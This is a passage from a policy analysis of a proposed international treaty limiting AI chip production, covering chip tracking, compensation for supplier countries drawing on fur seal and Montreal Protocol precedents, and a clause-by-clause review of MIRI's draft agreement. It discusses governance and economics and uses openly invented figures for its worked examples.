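Governments could avoid some visits if chips had built-in location tracking. The Chip Security Act, another of the bills in the defence package, would require location tracking or other inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia used to warn, through an industry group, that tracking might not be feasible. But in December it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American government auditors where Nvidia's processors are, according to Eastland.

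China objected to the idea long before that. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip that Washington had just decided to let the company sell again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The accusation was convenient for a government that wanted its companies to buy Huawei's chips, and the regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Still, a Chinese buyer cannot easily check what an American chip's built-in software can do, and a later update could change it.

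The planned American system would also be unequal, because it would track chips in Malaysia and Germany but not the far larger number in the United States, and it would report to only one government. A treaty could apply tracking to the chips in every member country, including those made by Huawei, and send the results to an international inspectorate. Chinese and American engineers could each take apart chips picked at random from shipments, and examine the tracking software and any update to it before owners installed it. The treaty should forbid any feature that lets an outsider switch chips off, because a government that feared losing its data centres in a crisis would have good reason to keep some of its chips out of the system.

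## Compensating the countries and firms that lose

The same rules will cost some supplier countries more than others. A ban on selling chipmaking machines to non-parties would probably cost the Netherlands a much larger share of its economy than it would cost the United States. Negotiators can make up some of the difference with side payments, which are money, goods or access that other members give a country so that joining leaves it no worse off. The evidence on how to design these payments comes from older treaties and published proposals for AI. The calculations below use the same invented figures as the earlier examples.

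### How far $84 billion would go

The $12,000 levy on 7 million chips raises $84 billion a year, and restoring the chipmakers' old profit would take $30 billion of it. The toolmaker lost $14 billion of sales but no longer has the cost of building those machines, so if it earned 30% on each sale, it lost about $4 billion of profit. Compensating both leaves about $50 billion, which is about half of the $102 billion that chip buyers have lost.

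Payments can move the $52 billion annual loss from one country to another but can't remove it. The loss arises because factories don't make 3 million chips that people wanted, so nobody receives the value those chips would have had. The treaty is worth having only if the added safety is worth more than $52 billion a year.

Governments can still choose who bears the cost. In the earlier case, one country is home to all the makers and buys 60% of the chips. Buyers in other countries lose about $41 billion. The $50 billion would cover that loss and leave $9 billion for buyers in the makers' country, who lose $61 billion. The rest of the world would then be no worse off commercially, and the makers' country would bear the whole $52 billion. Its government might agree to this if it were very worried about advanced AI. Otherwise it would ask the others to accept part of the loss.

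### The terms of a payment

Drafters first have to decide who qualifies, which depends on what the payments are for. If the aim is to get the treaty signed, the money should go to countries that could wreck it by staying out, such as those that make lithography machines or memory. If the aim is fairness, poor countries that can no longer afford chips have a better claim, although most could do little to stop the treaty. Firms that supply the chip makers with wafers, memory and packaging could also claim compensation, since they lose up to $30 billion of orders in the example. If they too earned a 30% profit on those orders, compensating them would use up the last $9 billion.

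Paying governments would be simpler than paying firms. Some firms gain from a limit, and a government can tax them to help the firms that lose. A country whose chipmakers gain $5 billion and whose toolmakers lose $4 billion doesn't need foreign money.

The choice of baseline matters even more. If the earlier freeze at 10 million chips came with a levy of $20,000 on each, neither buyers nor makers would be worse off than the year before, but together they would be $300 billion worse off than without the treaty. The levy would raise only $200 billion, too little to cover that loss. Measuring losses against a world without the treaty also requires a forecast, and every claimant will prefer the one that raises its claim. Negotiators could instead start from sales in a year before anyone proposed the treaty and write an agreed growth rate into the text.

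Cash lets the recipient buy whatever it needs most. Payments in chips or AI services may win approval more easily from a supplier country's legislature, since the money goes to the country's own companies, but they can also spread the technology the treaty is meant to limit.

The money can come from the levy or from national budgets. Budget contributions are easier to arrange at first, because governments already pay for international bodies this way, but legislatures have to approve them every year or every few years.

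How long payments should last depends on the kind of loss. Buyers lose for as long as the cap lasts, while a toolmaker can gradually move its engineers to other products. If the toolmaker's annual payment started at $4 billion and fell by $800 million each year, it would receive $12 billion over five years instead of $20 billion, and it would have a reason to look for other work.

Finally, the treaty has to specify what proof of compliance a country must give to be paid. The other members could pay part of each year's sum in advance and the rest after inspectors had compared a toolmaker's deliveries with its production records. The advance would mean that the country did not have to give up its sales relying entirely on a promise of later payment, and holding back the rest would let the other members withhold money if it cheated.

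### Sealskins for Canada and Japan

Negotiators solved a similar problem in 1911. Most North Pacific fur seals bred on the Pribilof Islands off Alaska, while others bred on smaller grounds owned by Russia and Japan. Hunters on land could pick out young males and spare the mothers, but Canadian and Japanese crews shot seals in the open sea, where they killed many females and lost many bodies that sank. By 1911 the American herd had shrunk from millions to a small fraction of that.

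Under the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, banned their people from hunting seals at sea north of the 30th parallel. They closed their ports to sealing ships and banned imports of skins from these herds unless the government that owned the breeding islands had certified them. This left commercial hunting to the countries that owned the islands. In return, the United States and Russia each promised 15% of their yearly skins to Canada and 15% to Japan. Japan, which owned the small Robben Island, promised 10% of its skins each to the United States, Russia and Canada.

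A percentage of the skins is worth nothing if the herd's owner stops hunting, and the United States kept the right to stop so that its herd could grow. It therefore guaranteed Canada and Japan at least 1,000 skins each in any year when it hunted commercially, and $10,000 each in any year when it did not. It also advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the convention took effect. The United States could recover this money by keeping some of their skins, valued at London prices, and an umpire would settle disputes over the value. If the American herd fell below 100,000, the United States could stop both hunting and payments. Russia and Japan could suspend hunting freely only for the first five years. After that, they normally had to take at least 5% of their herds each year, so that the other countries would receive something.

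The guarantee soon mattered, because in 1912 Congress stopped commercial hunting on the Pribilofs for five years. The American herd grew to more than a million by the 1940s. Japan gave notice in 1940 that it would withdraw, complaining that the seals ate too many fish, and the convention ended the next year. After the war, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States made a similar bargain in the 1957 *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*.

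The convention fixed each country's percentage in advance, so nobody could get a bigger share by building more ships. A chip treaty could copy that, as well as the advance payment and the guaranteed minimum. But the bargain worked mainly because the ban on hunting at sea produced more seals, so the owners of the islands could give away part of the catch and still gain. A chip treaty couldn't copy this, because a cap reduces the supply of chips and its benefit is safety, which a government can't hand over as compensation.

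Under the 1911 fur seal treaty, Canada and Japan received a percentage of the skins, so they got more as the herd recovered. In a chip treaty, a percentage of a fixed levy on each chip would bring in more money under a looser cap. The recipients would then have the same reason to favour loosening the cap as the finance ministries that collect the levy. Paying them fixed yearly sums would avoid that.

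### What DuPont stood to gain

The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. DuPont, the world's leading maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in September 1986 without being paid to. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's commercial interest was an important reason.

CFCs had become a poor business. In the 1970s, American consumers and regulators turned against spray cans that contained them, which left factories with too much capacity. Inflation-adjusted prices then stayed flat for more than ten years. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with higher margins, because few companies could make them. But customers would not switch while CFCs were cheap, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them. The higher price would deter few buyers, since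 the chemical was only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

However, some evidence counts against the idea that DuPont planned the ban for profit. In the early 1980s it stopped funding its research into substitutes. Its managers expected the US government to impose strict rules anyway, and preferred a weaker international agreement that also bound their European competitors. They wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while American regulators wanted ten. On 4 March 1988, months after governments had signed the protocol, DuPont's chairman wrote to senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts, according to the Greenpeace report *Du Pont*. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Smith (1998) finds DuPont's real strategy hard to establish because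 the company gave different explanations to different audiences.

The profits were also uncertain. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, or not to clean them at all, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed some of the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs, a group of substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of the old demand. Falkner (2005) points out that the industries that used CFCs had more influence on the treaty after 1987, when the chemical makers no longer controlled how quickly customers switched away from CFCs.

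Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the protocol needed public alarm, scientific evidence and commercial incentives together, which seems a fair reading. Chip negotiators could therefore ask whether a company sells the replacement for the product it would lose. A chipmaker that had to stop selling ordinary AI chips, but could charge more for the tamper-proof ones the treaty required, might need no compensation. ASML has no replacement for the lithography machines it could no longer sell to non-parties.

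### The Multilateral Fund

Developing countries had a stronger case for payment than DuPont. They argued that industrialised countries used more than 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem. But developing countries' own use was growing fast enough to undo the treaty if they stayed out. In London in June 1990, the industrialised countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply. They also promised to make the new technology easier to obtain, but refused to make companies license it.

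Developing countries qualified if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person each year. The Fund pays the agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of making or using substitutes for the controlled chemicals. For example, if a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to work with a different gas, the Fund can pay for the conversion, but not for an expansion the owner wanted anyway. Industrialised countries contribute roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues.

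An executive committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the spending, and neither group can outvote the other. The committee meets twice a year and pays UN agencies and the World Bank to carry out the projects, rather than simply transferring money to governments. In 2025 it approved $138 million for 286 projects (Multilateral Fund, *2025*, 2025). The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* gives a total of $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, while the Fund's home page gives $4.3 billion and 10,198 projects.

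The Fund's budgets also show why recipients should check how much of a budget is new money. Members agreed on $540 million for 2021 to 2023, of which $475 million was new, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was almost 80% larger, at $965 million, but new contributions rose by only 11%, to about $526 million. The rest was about $429 million from the previous period and $11 million in interest, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, and governments met in Kigali in November 2026 to negotiate the next budget (allAfrica's *Rwanda*).

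The invented levy in the chip example raises about 600 times as much in a year as the Fund approved in 2025. The Fund needed so little money because factories that switched chemicals could keep selling refrigerators. Nobody has an equally good substitute for AI chips, so a country that gives some up loses much of what those chips would have produced.

Payment did not always secure compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the treaty had banned, were rising again. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, even though China had accepted money from the Fund to end CFC production. The Chinese government cracked down, and the emissions fell. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a gap between the emissions of another gas, HFC-23, that countries declare and those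 measured in the air. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) includes money for pilot projects to improve this monitoring. Hidden chip production leaves no such trace, so a chip treaty would depend much more on inspecting factories before paying out money.

### Offers of chips, models and money

Published proposals for AI agreements offer countries several benefits besides cash. These benefits differ in whether a supplier could take them back and in how much they would spread the capability that makes AI dangerous.

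*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep chips and large-scale computing from countries that refused to join. Poorer members would help design the benefits and choose from options including cheap access to advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training, and cash. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to AI hardware and software.

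A supplier could almost immediately cut off access to models and computing capacity that it hosts, but it could not take back training or cash it had already provided. O'Keefe recognises that a country might join, collect chips or model weights (the files needed to run a copy of the model), and then leave with them. He therefore wants benefits that help the recipient but remain safe if it defects, and he admits that nobody has yet worked out how to design such benefits or fund the scheme. A chip levy could provide the money, though O'Keefe doesn't propose one.

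In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes offering countries access to the chips themselves. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if an international agency had found that it followed agreed safety rules. If it broke the rules, exporters would stop selling to it until it complied again. Belfield argues that this would work because chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to stay competitive for long.

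That argument is weaker under a treaty that caps production. If new chips become scarce or stop improving as fast, old ones stay valuable longer, and a country that leaves the treaty can do more with the chips it already has. Chips that run safe models can also train dangerous ones, so the scheme relies heavily on the agency's inspections.

The agreement also compensates few of the countries that lose. A country that can freely buy chips today would have to accept inspections to keep that access. Exporting countries would get nothing for lost sales. China has more to gain, because American rules currently prevent it from buying the best chips and complying with the agreement would offer a way to get them. Belfield acknowledges that China might still see the agreement as hostile, that the agreement would encourage smuggling, and that countries might resent it as they resent the division between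 nuclear and non-nuclear states.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) compare a wider range of options without recommending a particular treaty. They divide the options into sharing the inputs to AI development (such as compute and data), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. For compute, they favour shared pools, similar to the European physics laboratory CERN, or subsidies for renting it. A provider can increase, reduce or withdraw rented compute as circumstances change.

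Some offers of compensation might be worth less than they seem. Computing power is of little use to a country without engineers or reliable electricity, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Paid access to a leading chatbot cost $20 a month in January 2025, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, so a subsidy could help. But capable models were already free to download, and a country won't give up much for access it can get without signing anything. Sharing AI technology with a country that is behind might also persuade it to join a race it had thought it could not win.

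| What members share | Who discusses it | Could the supplier withdraw it at will? | Would it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | O'Keefe; Dennis and colleagues | Only future payments | Only if the recipient spends it on AI development |
| Use of models that the supplier hosts | O'Keefe; Dennis and colleagues | Yes | Some, though the supplier can block dangerous requests |
| Computing power that the supplier hosts | O'Keefe; Dennis and colleagues | Yes | Little if it only runs approved models, much more if users can train their own |
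| Chips | Belfield; Dennis and colleagues | Only future deliveries | Yes, unless inspectors can check their use |
| Models that anyone can download | Dennis and colleagues | No | Yes, if the models are dangerous |

Recipients have the least reason to trust the benefits that are safest for the supplier. A country that closed its own chip plants in return for American cloud computing would have to worry that the United States might cut off its access during an unrelated trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones. A treaty could reduce this danger by letting a supplier withdraw access only after an independent body had found a violation, except in a narrowly defined emergency. It could also place the computers in a third country that neither side controlled.

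Money seems the best compensation for most losses. It spreads less capability than chips do, and a recipient keeps what it has already received. Hosted models and computing power would be a useful addition for countries that want AI services more than an AI industry, but they would not satisfy a government that wants its own chips because it fears depending on foreigners.

### How side payments go wrong

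Companies that expect compensation have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and they sometimes exaggerate even when they don't expect any. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects such warnings. Maxwell and Briscoe report that by 1991 DuPont executives were urging the US government to speed up the timetable, and American production for most uses ended at the end of 1995. The warning may have been honest, since substitutes were advancing quickly, but a treaty that based its payments on it would have paid far too much.

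A chip treaty should therefore compensate companies for lost profit rather than lost sales, minus what they earned by selling to other buyers. During a shortage, those other sales may cover the whole loss. Auditors would need the same detailed sales figures that the House committee requested from the toolmakers.

Even an honest claimant may not need the whole payment. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* describes Brazilian manufacturers that converted entire product lines although the Multilateral Fund had paid for only part of the work. UNIDO, which runs the project, treats this as evidence that small grants lead to larger investments, but some of the companies might have converted without a grant.

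Payments can also encourage the activity they are supposed to end. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that some plants had a reason to make more refrigerant just to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

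A government could similarly build a chip plant, or threaten to, so that others would pay to close it. The Multilateral Fund limits this with cut-off dates. For the original chemicals, it refused to pay to convert production lines installed after July 1995. A chip treaty could pay only for plants and tools in use before negotiations became public. But a country with a real plan for its first advanced factory would then get nothing, while one that had already built a dozen would be paid for all of them. Promising latecomers a small fixed sum, unrelated to what they built, would be fairer without rewarding a rush to build.

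The hardest problem is that a new government may not keep its predecessor's promises. In 2014 President Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries limit climate change and adapt to it. The United States had paid $1 billion when President Trump stopped the payments in 2017. Governments also often fail to deliver aid even when power has not changed hands. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income.

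A broken promise is more dangerous when the recipient has given up weapons or technology in return. In October 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium programme under an agreement with the United States, which promised to arrange two nuclear power reactors by a target date of 2003 and to provide 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. Republicans won control of Congress a month later and resisted paying for the agreement. Oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had been pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. When the Bush administration confronted North Korea about this that autumn, the oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled inspectors and restarted its old reactor. Each government could blame the other, and no neutral body had the power to decide which had to act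 first.

It is much harder for a new government to withhold money that is already outside its control. The treaty could send levy revenue straight to an international fund, rather than through national budgets, and require the fund to hold two or three years of payments in reserve. A member could still leave or stop collecting the levy, but the reserve would give recipients time to respond.

Recipients also need a remedy if the reserve runs out. The 1990 amendment to the Montreal Protocol states that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving the promised money and technology. A chip treaty could go further and relax an unpaid country's limits in stages. For example, the country might be allowed to order new machines after one year without payment and to install them after two. That would put pressure on the payers without letting one missed instalment immediately restart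 the competition.

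## Checking a draft treaty clause by clause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the fullest published draft of a chip treaty, with fifteen articles and commentary. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think that could take decades, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

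Members would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, members would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

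The training limit alone would reduce chipmakers' sales, as in the earlier example of a ban on large runs. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. How much each country loses depends on less prominent clauses about votes, sales, research and payments.

### Two countries with vetoes

Article III creates an Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget and can overrule the treaty's technical staff. The United States and China are its only initial members, and each has a veto. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two countries. Under Article XIV, the two countries can also amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves. Other treaty members may recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have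 no vote on amendments.

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would therefore have no formal say over rules for machines and memory that few others can make. South Korea would also find it hard to leave in protest. Under Article XV, a departing country must give a year's notice and then remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The draft defines an advanced chip as any made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which the industry has had since about 2011. By leaving, South Korea could lose most of its chip industry, even the factories that make memory for phones.

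Inspections would be unequal too. A challenge inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each block one on their own soil, but South Korea could not. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Article X also requires the technical staff to pass everything they learn, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The staff must protect commercial secrets, but TSMC's production records could still reach two governments whose companies compete with it.

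China gains the most from Article III. It would have the same veto as the United States while holding, by the earlier estimates, between a thirtieth and a fifth as much compute. The veto might make it easier for China to accept a smaller stock of chips. The two countries would also pay the whole regular budget, so supplier countries would at least not have to fund the inspections.

Scher and colleagues limited the council because a smaller group can change the rules faster, and AI changes quickly. They expect countries with special leverage over AI to negotiate for seats. That is reasonable, but a supplier country has the most bargaining power before it signs. It could ask for this addition:

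> A decision under Article VI, or an amendment to that article, also requires the agreement of two of the following Parties: Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

Any two of the three could then delay a restriction that Washington and Beijing thought urgent, or demand looser rules on machine sales in return for their votes. To limit the damage, the council could impose emergency restrictions for 30 days without those votes. The head of the technical staff already has a similar 30-day power over training limits, cluster sizes and research rules.

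The draft also sets no conditions for its entry into force, so it could take effect before most supplier countries had joined. The market-share thresholds described earlier would prevent this, but they would let each large supplier delay the treaty.

### Easy sales of chips, hard sales of machines

Under Article VI, the technical staff would track chip sales between members and normally approve them. The staff would normally refuse sales of chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties. The sale of a chipmaking machine between members would need the agreement of the whole council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the machine or later leave the treaty.

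Companies whose factories are already equipped would benefit, TSMC most of all. ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American toolmakers would lose sales, and a country such as India that hopes to build its first advanced factory would need permission from both Washington and Beijing. The rule also covers sales within a country, so Applied Materials would need China's consent to equip an AI chip factory in Arizona, and Naura would need American consent to equip one in Shanghai. Each government could block the other's equipment purchases, but if both refused every sale, American companies could still order chips from TSMC, while China would have only its own much weaker factories.

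The commentary's reason is that machines keep producing chips long after a country leaves the treaty. Scher and colleagues also see permission to make and own chips under supervision as an incentive to join. This incentive is weaker for China than it looks. The technical staff's approval would allow an American company to sell, but Article VI doesn't oblige the United States to lift its own export controls, so China could accept every limit in the treaty and still be unable to buy Nvidia's best chips.

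ASML's losses would depend on a definition that the draft leaves unfinished. Article VI restricts machines for making AI chips but lets members trade freely in machines for making other advanced chips, even though the same lithography machine can print both. If the final definition covered every machine capable of making AI chips, ASML would need the council's approval for most of its advanced sales. If it covered only machines intended for AI chips, a buyer could claim to be making phone chips. The article also doesn't mention spare parts or servicing, which caused much trouble under the export controls.

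A toolmaking country could propose a rule that protects its routine business:

> The Council decides on each machine sale within 60 days, using published criteria. It normally approves replacement machines, parts and servicing for monitored factories.

New machines are usually faster than the ones they replace, so factories could gradually increase their capacity under this rule. Inspectors would have to confirm that the old machine was gone and compare the two machines' output. A deadline might also push the council to decide before it had investigated a buyer, unless a missed deadline counted as a refusal.

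Under the draft's definitions, high-bandwidth memory is neither an AI chip nor a chipmaking machine. Sales to non-parties would therefore come under a looser rule for other advanced chips, which requires authorisation but does not presume refusal. South Korea would keep some customers, but a non-party with its own chip designers might get the component that Huawei has found hardest to obtain. Adding high-bandwidth memory to the list of goods normally refused to non-parties would close this gap. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would lose those customers, but could probably sell to others while memory is scarce.

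### A production cap with no owner

Article VI also lets the council limit how many AI chips are made each year. Scher and colleagues want to let owners replace old chips and expand modestly, without letting any country build up enough capacity to race ahead after leaving the treaty. But they don't specify who may make the permitted chips, who keeps any profit from scarcity, or whether a fast chip counts for more toward the limit than a slow one.

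In the worked example, this leaves tens of billions of dollars a year undecided. Under the ban on large training runs, the four makers earn $70 billion a year. If the council then adds a cap of 5 million chips, the price rises from $20,000 to about $31,400, and if the makers receive free permits, they earn about $107 billion, slightly more than before the treaty. The surplus of the remaining buyers falls from $140 billion to about $71 billion. Chipmakers that opposed the training ban would therefore have good reason to lobby for a cap.

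The council's two members would probably favour their own companies, since no clause tells them to do anything else. Nvidia and Huawei might receive most of the permits, and TSMC would lose bargaining power because it could not make a chip without one of their permits. A new chip designer in South Korea or Europe would have no government on the council to argue for it. The article should at least force the two governments to settle these matters openly:

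> No production limit takes effect until the Council has published how it counts chips, who receives the permits and who receives any revenue from them.

An argument over money could then delay a limit needed for safety. The council could avoid this by dividing only the first year's permits according to each maker's output in some year before MIRI published its draft. The makers that gained from this temporary rule would resist replacing it, so it should expire automatically.

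### Research on better chips

Article VIII restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or help someone evade inspection. This includes research on general AI training methods, better ways to make AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. The technical staff would sort this research into controlled and prohibited categories, and their reviewers could examine the controlled research.

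Safety is a plausible reason for including chips. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, so inspectors would find it harder to detect. Scher and colleagues also worry that researchers might find a way to make AI chips outside the few factories that inspectors can watch.

Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix seem to gain because no competitor could overtake them with a better product. How much they gain depends on what counts as an improvement, which the draft leaves unclear. If it means going beyond the best technology in the world, SMIC could still catch up with TSMC. Chinese negotiators would have reason to fear the other reading, going beyond what a company can already do, because SMIC would then have to stay several years behind for as long as the treaty lasted.

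The leaders would also lose sales. Nvidia sells many of its chips to customers who want to replace an older, slower generation. Suppose owners have 28 million chips in use and replace each after four years. They then buy 7 million a year. If no better chip is coming and they keep each for seven years, they buy only 4 million a year. ASML would have a similar problem with its next generation of machines.

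The research rules would also expose the leaders' plans. Every member would have a representative in the division that reviews controlled research, so Chinese officials could see unreleased Nvidia designs, and American officials could see Huawei's. Many people would be involved. Scher and colleagues count almost 900,000 employees at ten leading hardware companies, though they think only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. To save money, they suggest monitoring the companies rather than each person.

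China would probably want a right to catch up:

> Research that only reproduces the performance of chips or machines already on sale when this Agreement takes effect is not restricted.

This change might be the most dangerous suggested so far. More countries could learn to make good AI chips, which would give inspectors more factories to watch and make it easier for a country to rebuild after leaving the treaty. American negotiators would surely object that the change allowed China to develop the EUV machines that export controls have kept from it. A compromise could let a company reproduce existing technology only in a factory that accepts permanent inspection, but inspectors still could not control what the company's engineers had learned.

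### Payments to owners, but not to suppliers

Under Appendix D of the draft, governments could buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored data centres. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repaired them. These measures are optional, although the commentary on Article V notes that the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

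Small owners would bear most of the burden of moving. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where it was and add monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. A university or start-up might therefore become a paying tenant of a cloud company it used to compete with. A government could require the larger sites to charge only what hosting costs them.

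No article or appendix provides payment to chipmakers, toolmakers or supplier countries for lost sales. The nearest thing is a general suggestion that countries could receive security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and that reluctant countries could face economic sanctions. An early stage of the plan would also pool resources so that countries could benefit from AI without running their own programmes. Neither measure would do much to make up for lost sales at a toolmaker such as ASML.

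A Dutch minister reading the agreement would see its costs and no payment to offset them, though its drafters did not set out to design compensation. Scher and Thiergart had left benefit sharing out of their earlier work on verification, and MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the previous version of the agreement, warns readers, "We are not policy experts".

Supplier countries get some protection from competition. Appendix B recommends keeping advanced chip development and supply chains in a small group of countries, even before an agreement begins. This makes inspection easier and helps Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands keep their positions. But a toolmaker gains little from this protection if its customers can no longer expand.

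A compensation clause could be short, with the details in an annex:

> For five years, the Parties pay each supplier country a declining share of the profit that its firms lose because of Article VI. Independent auditors verify the loss.

For the toolmaker in the earlier example, this might cost $12 billion over the five years. Under the draft, only the United States and China fund the regular budget, so Congress would have to vote money for ASML every year unless the treaty created another source, such as a levy on chips. A levy would be more reliable, but the council would first have to agree on a cap or another rule for collecting it.

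### A place for Taiwan

A chip treaty has to cover TSMC's factories, but China claims Taiwan and would not sign a treaty that recognised it as a separate state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan would declare that it considered itself bound by the treaty's principles and would open its factories to inspectors under a separate agreement.

Taiwan was an original member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but it stopped being a party after the People's Republic took its place at the United Nations in 1971, according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. It kept accepting inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, says on its page *IAEA* that Taiwan agreed to the agency's stricter inspection rules in 1998 through an exchange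 of letters. Inspectors now make unannounced visits as well as routine ones.

The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) covers nuclear transfers between Taiwan and the United States. The agency keeps lists of the nuclear material and equipment it monitors. Taiwan and the United States jointly report transfers between them, normally within two weeks of arrival. The United States suspends its right to inspect the listed items, but regains it if the agency can't do its job. Taiwan and the United States each promise not to use the items on their own list for military purposes. In a dispute between two parties, each names an arbitrator and those two choose a third, so Taiwan has an equal part in the process.

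A chip agreement could work in much the same way. Inspectors would keep lists of lithography machines and finished AI processors, Taiwan and the buyer's government would both report each shipment, and arbitrators would settle disputes over missing chips. Diplomats also have wording that avoids the question of statehood. In a message published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the president called the other side of a later nuclear cooperation agreement "the authorities on Taiwan".

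However, the nuclear arrangement has limits as a precedent. The IAEA's board approved the inspections in February 1971, eight months before Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations. China later joined an agency that already had the arrangement, but it could veto a new one for chips. Inspections also did not stop Taiwan from pursuing a secret weapons programme, which it ended in 1988 under American pressure. The United States had that influence partly because Taiwan depended on it for reactors and fuel. The United States now depends on Taiwan for chips, so Taiwan could demand more in return for cooperating.

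The draft itself would also need changing. Article I allows only Parties to own or operate AI chips and the means of making them, except where no supervision is needed, and Article VI presumes refusal of machine sales to non-parties. Read literally, these clauses would stop TSMC from making AI chips and ASML from supplying it, even if Taiwan accepted every inspection. And because Article X gives Beijing everything that inspectors learn, Taiwan would be opening its most valuable factories to a government that threatens to take them. One possible solution is:

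> Authorities that accept inspection under a separate agreement count as Parties for Articles I, V, VI and VII. Only the technical body's staff inspect their factories, and the Council receives only production totals and evidence of violations.

China would then know less about TSMC than about any other large chipmaker, and might demand the same secrecy for SMIC. If China got it, the United States would be less sure that SMIC was obeying the rules. Taiwan would still have no vote on the council and would depend on the United States to defend its interests there.

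### Warning signs once a treaty is in force

Even careful clauses can enrich the wrong companies, and if the treaty's members meet only every three years, as the draft proposes, they might discover this too late. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the conference may need to be more frequent. A treaty could instead require companies to report to its regulator every quarter, with a review every year, or sooner if a reported figure looks bad.

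A bad figure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the treaty is failing. SK Hynix's market share and China's share of Lam's revenue each moved by more than ten percentage points within a year with no treaty in place. Averaging the figures over four quarters would prevent some false alarms.

If the cap uses permits that makers can trade, the price of a permit helps to explain rising profits. If permits sell for almost nothing, makers don't want to produce more than the cap allows, so the cap can't be raising their profits. If permits are expensive, the cap is raising chip prices, even if it began to limit production only because demand for AI grew. Long contracts can hide the increase for a year or two, so the regulator should look at prices in new contracts separately.

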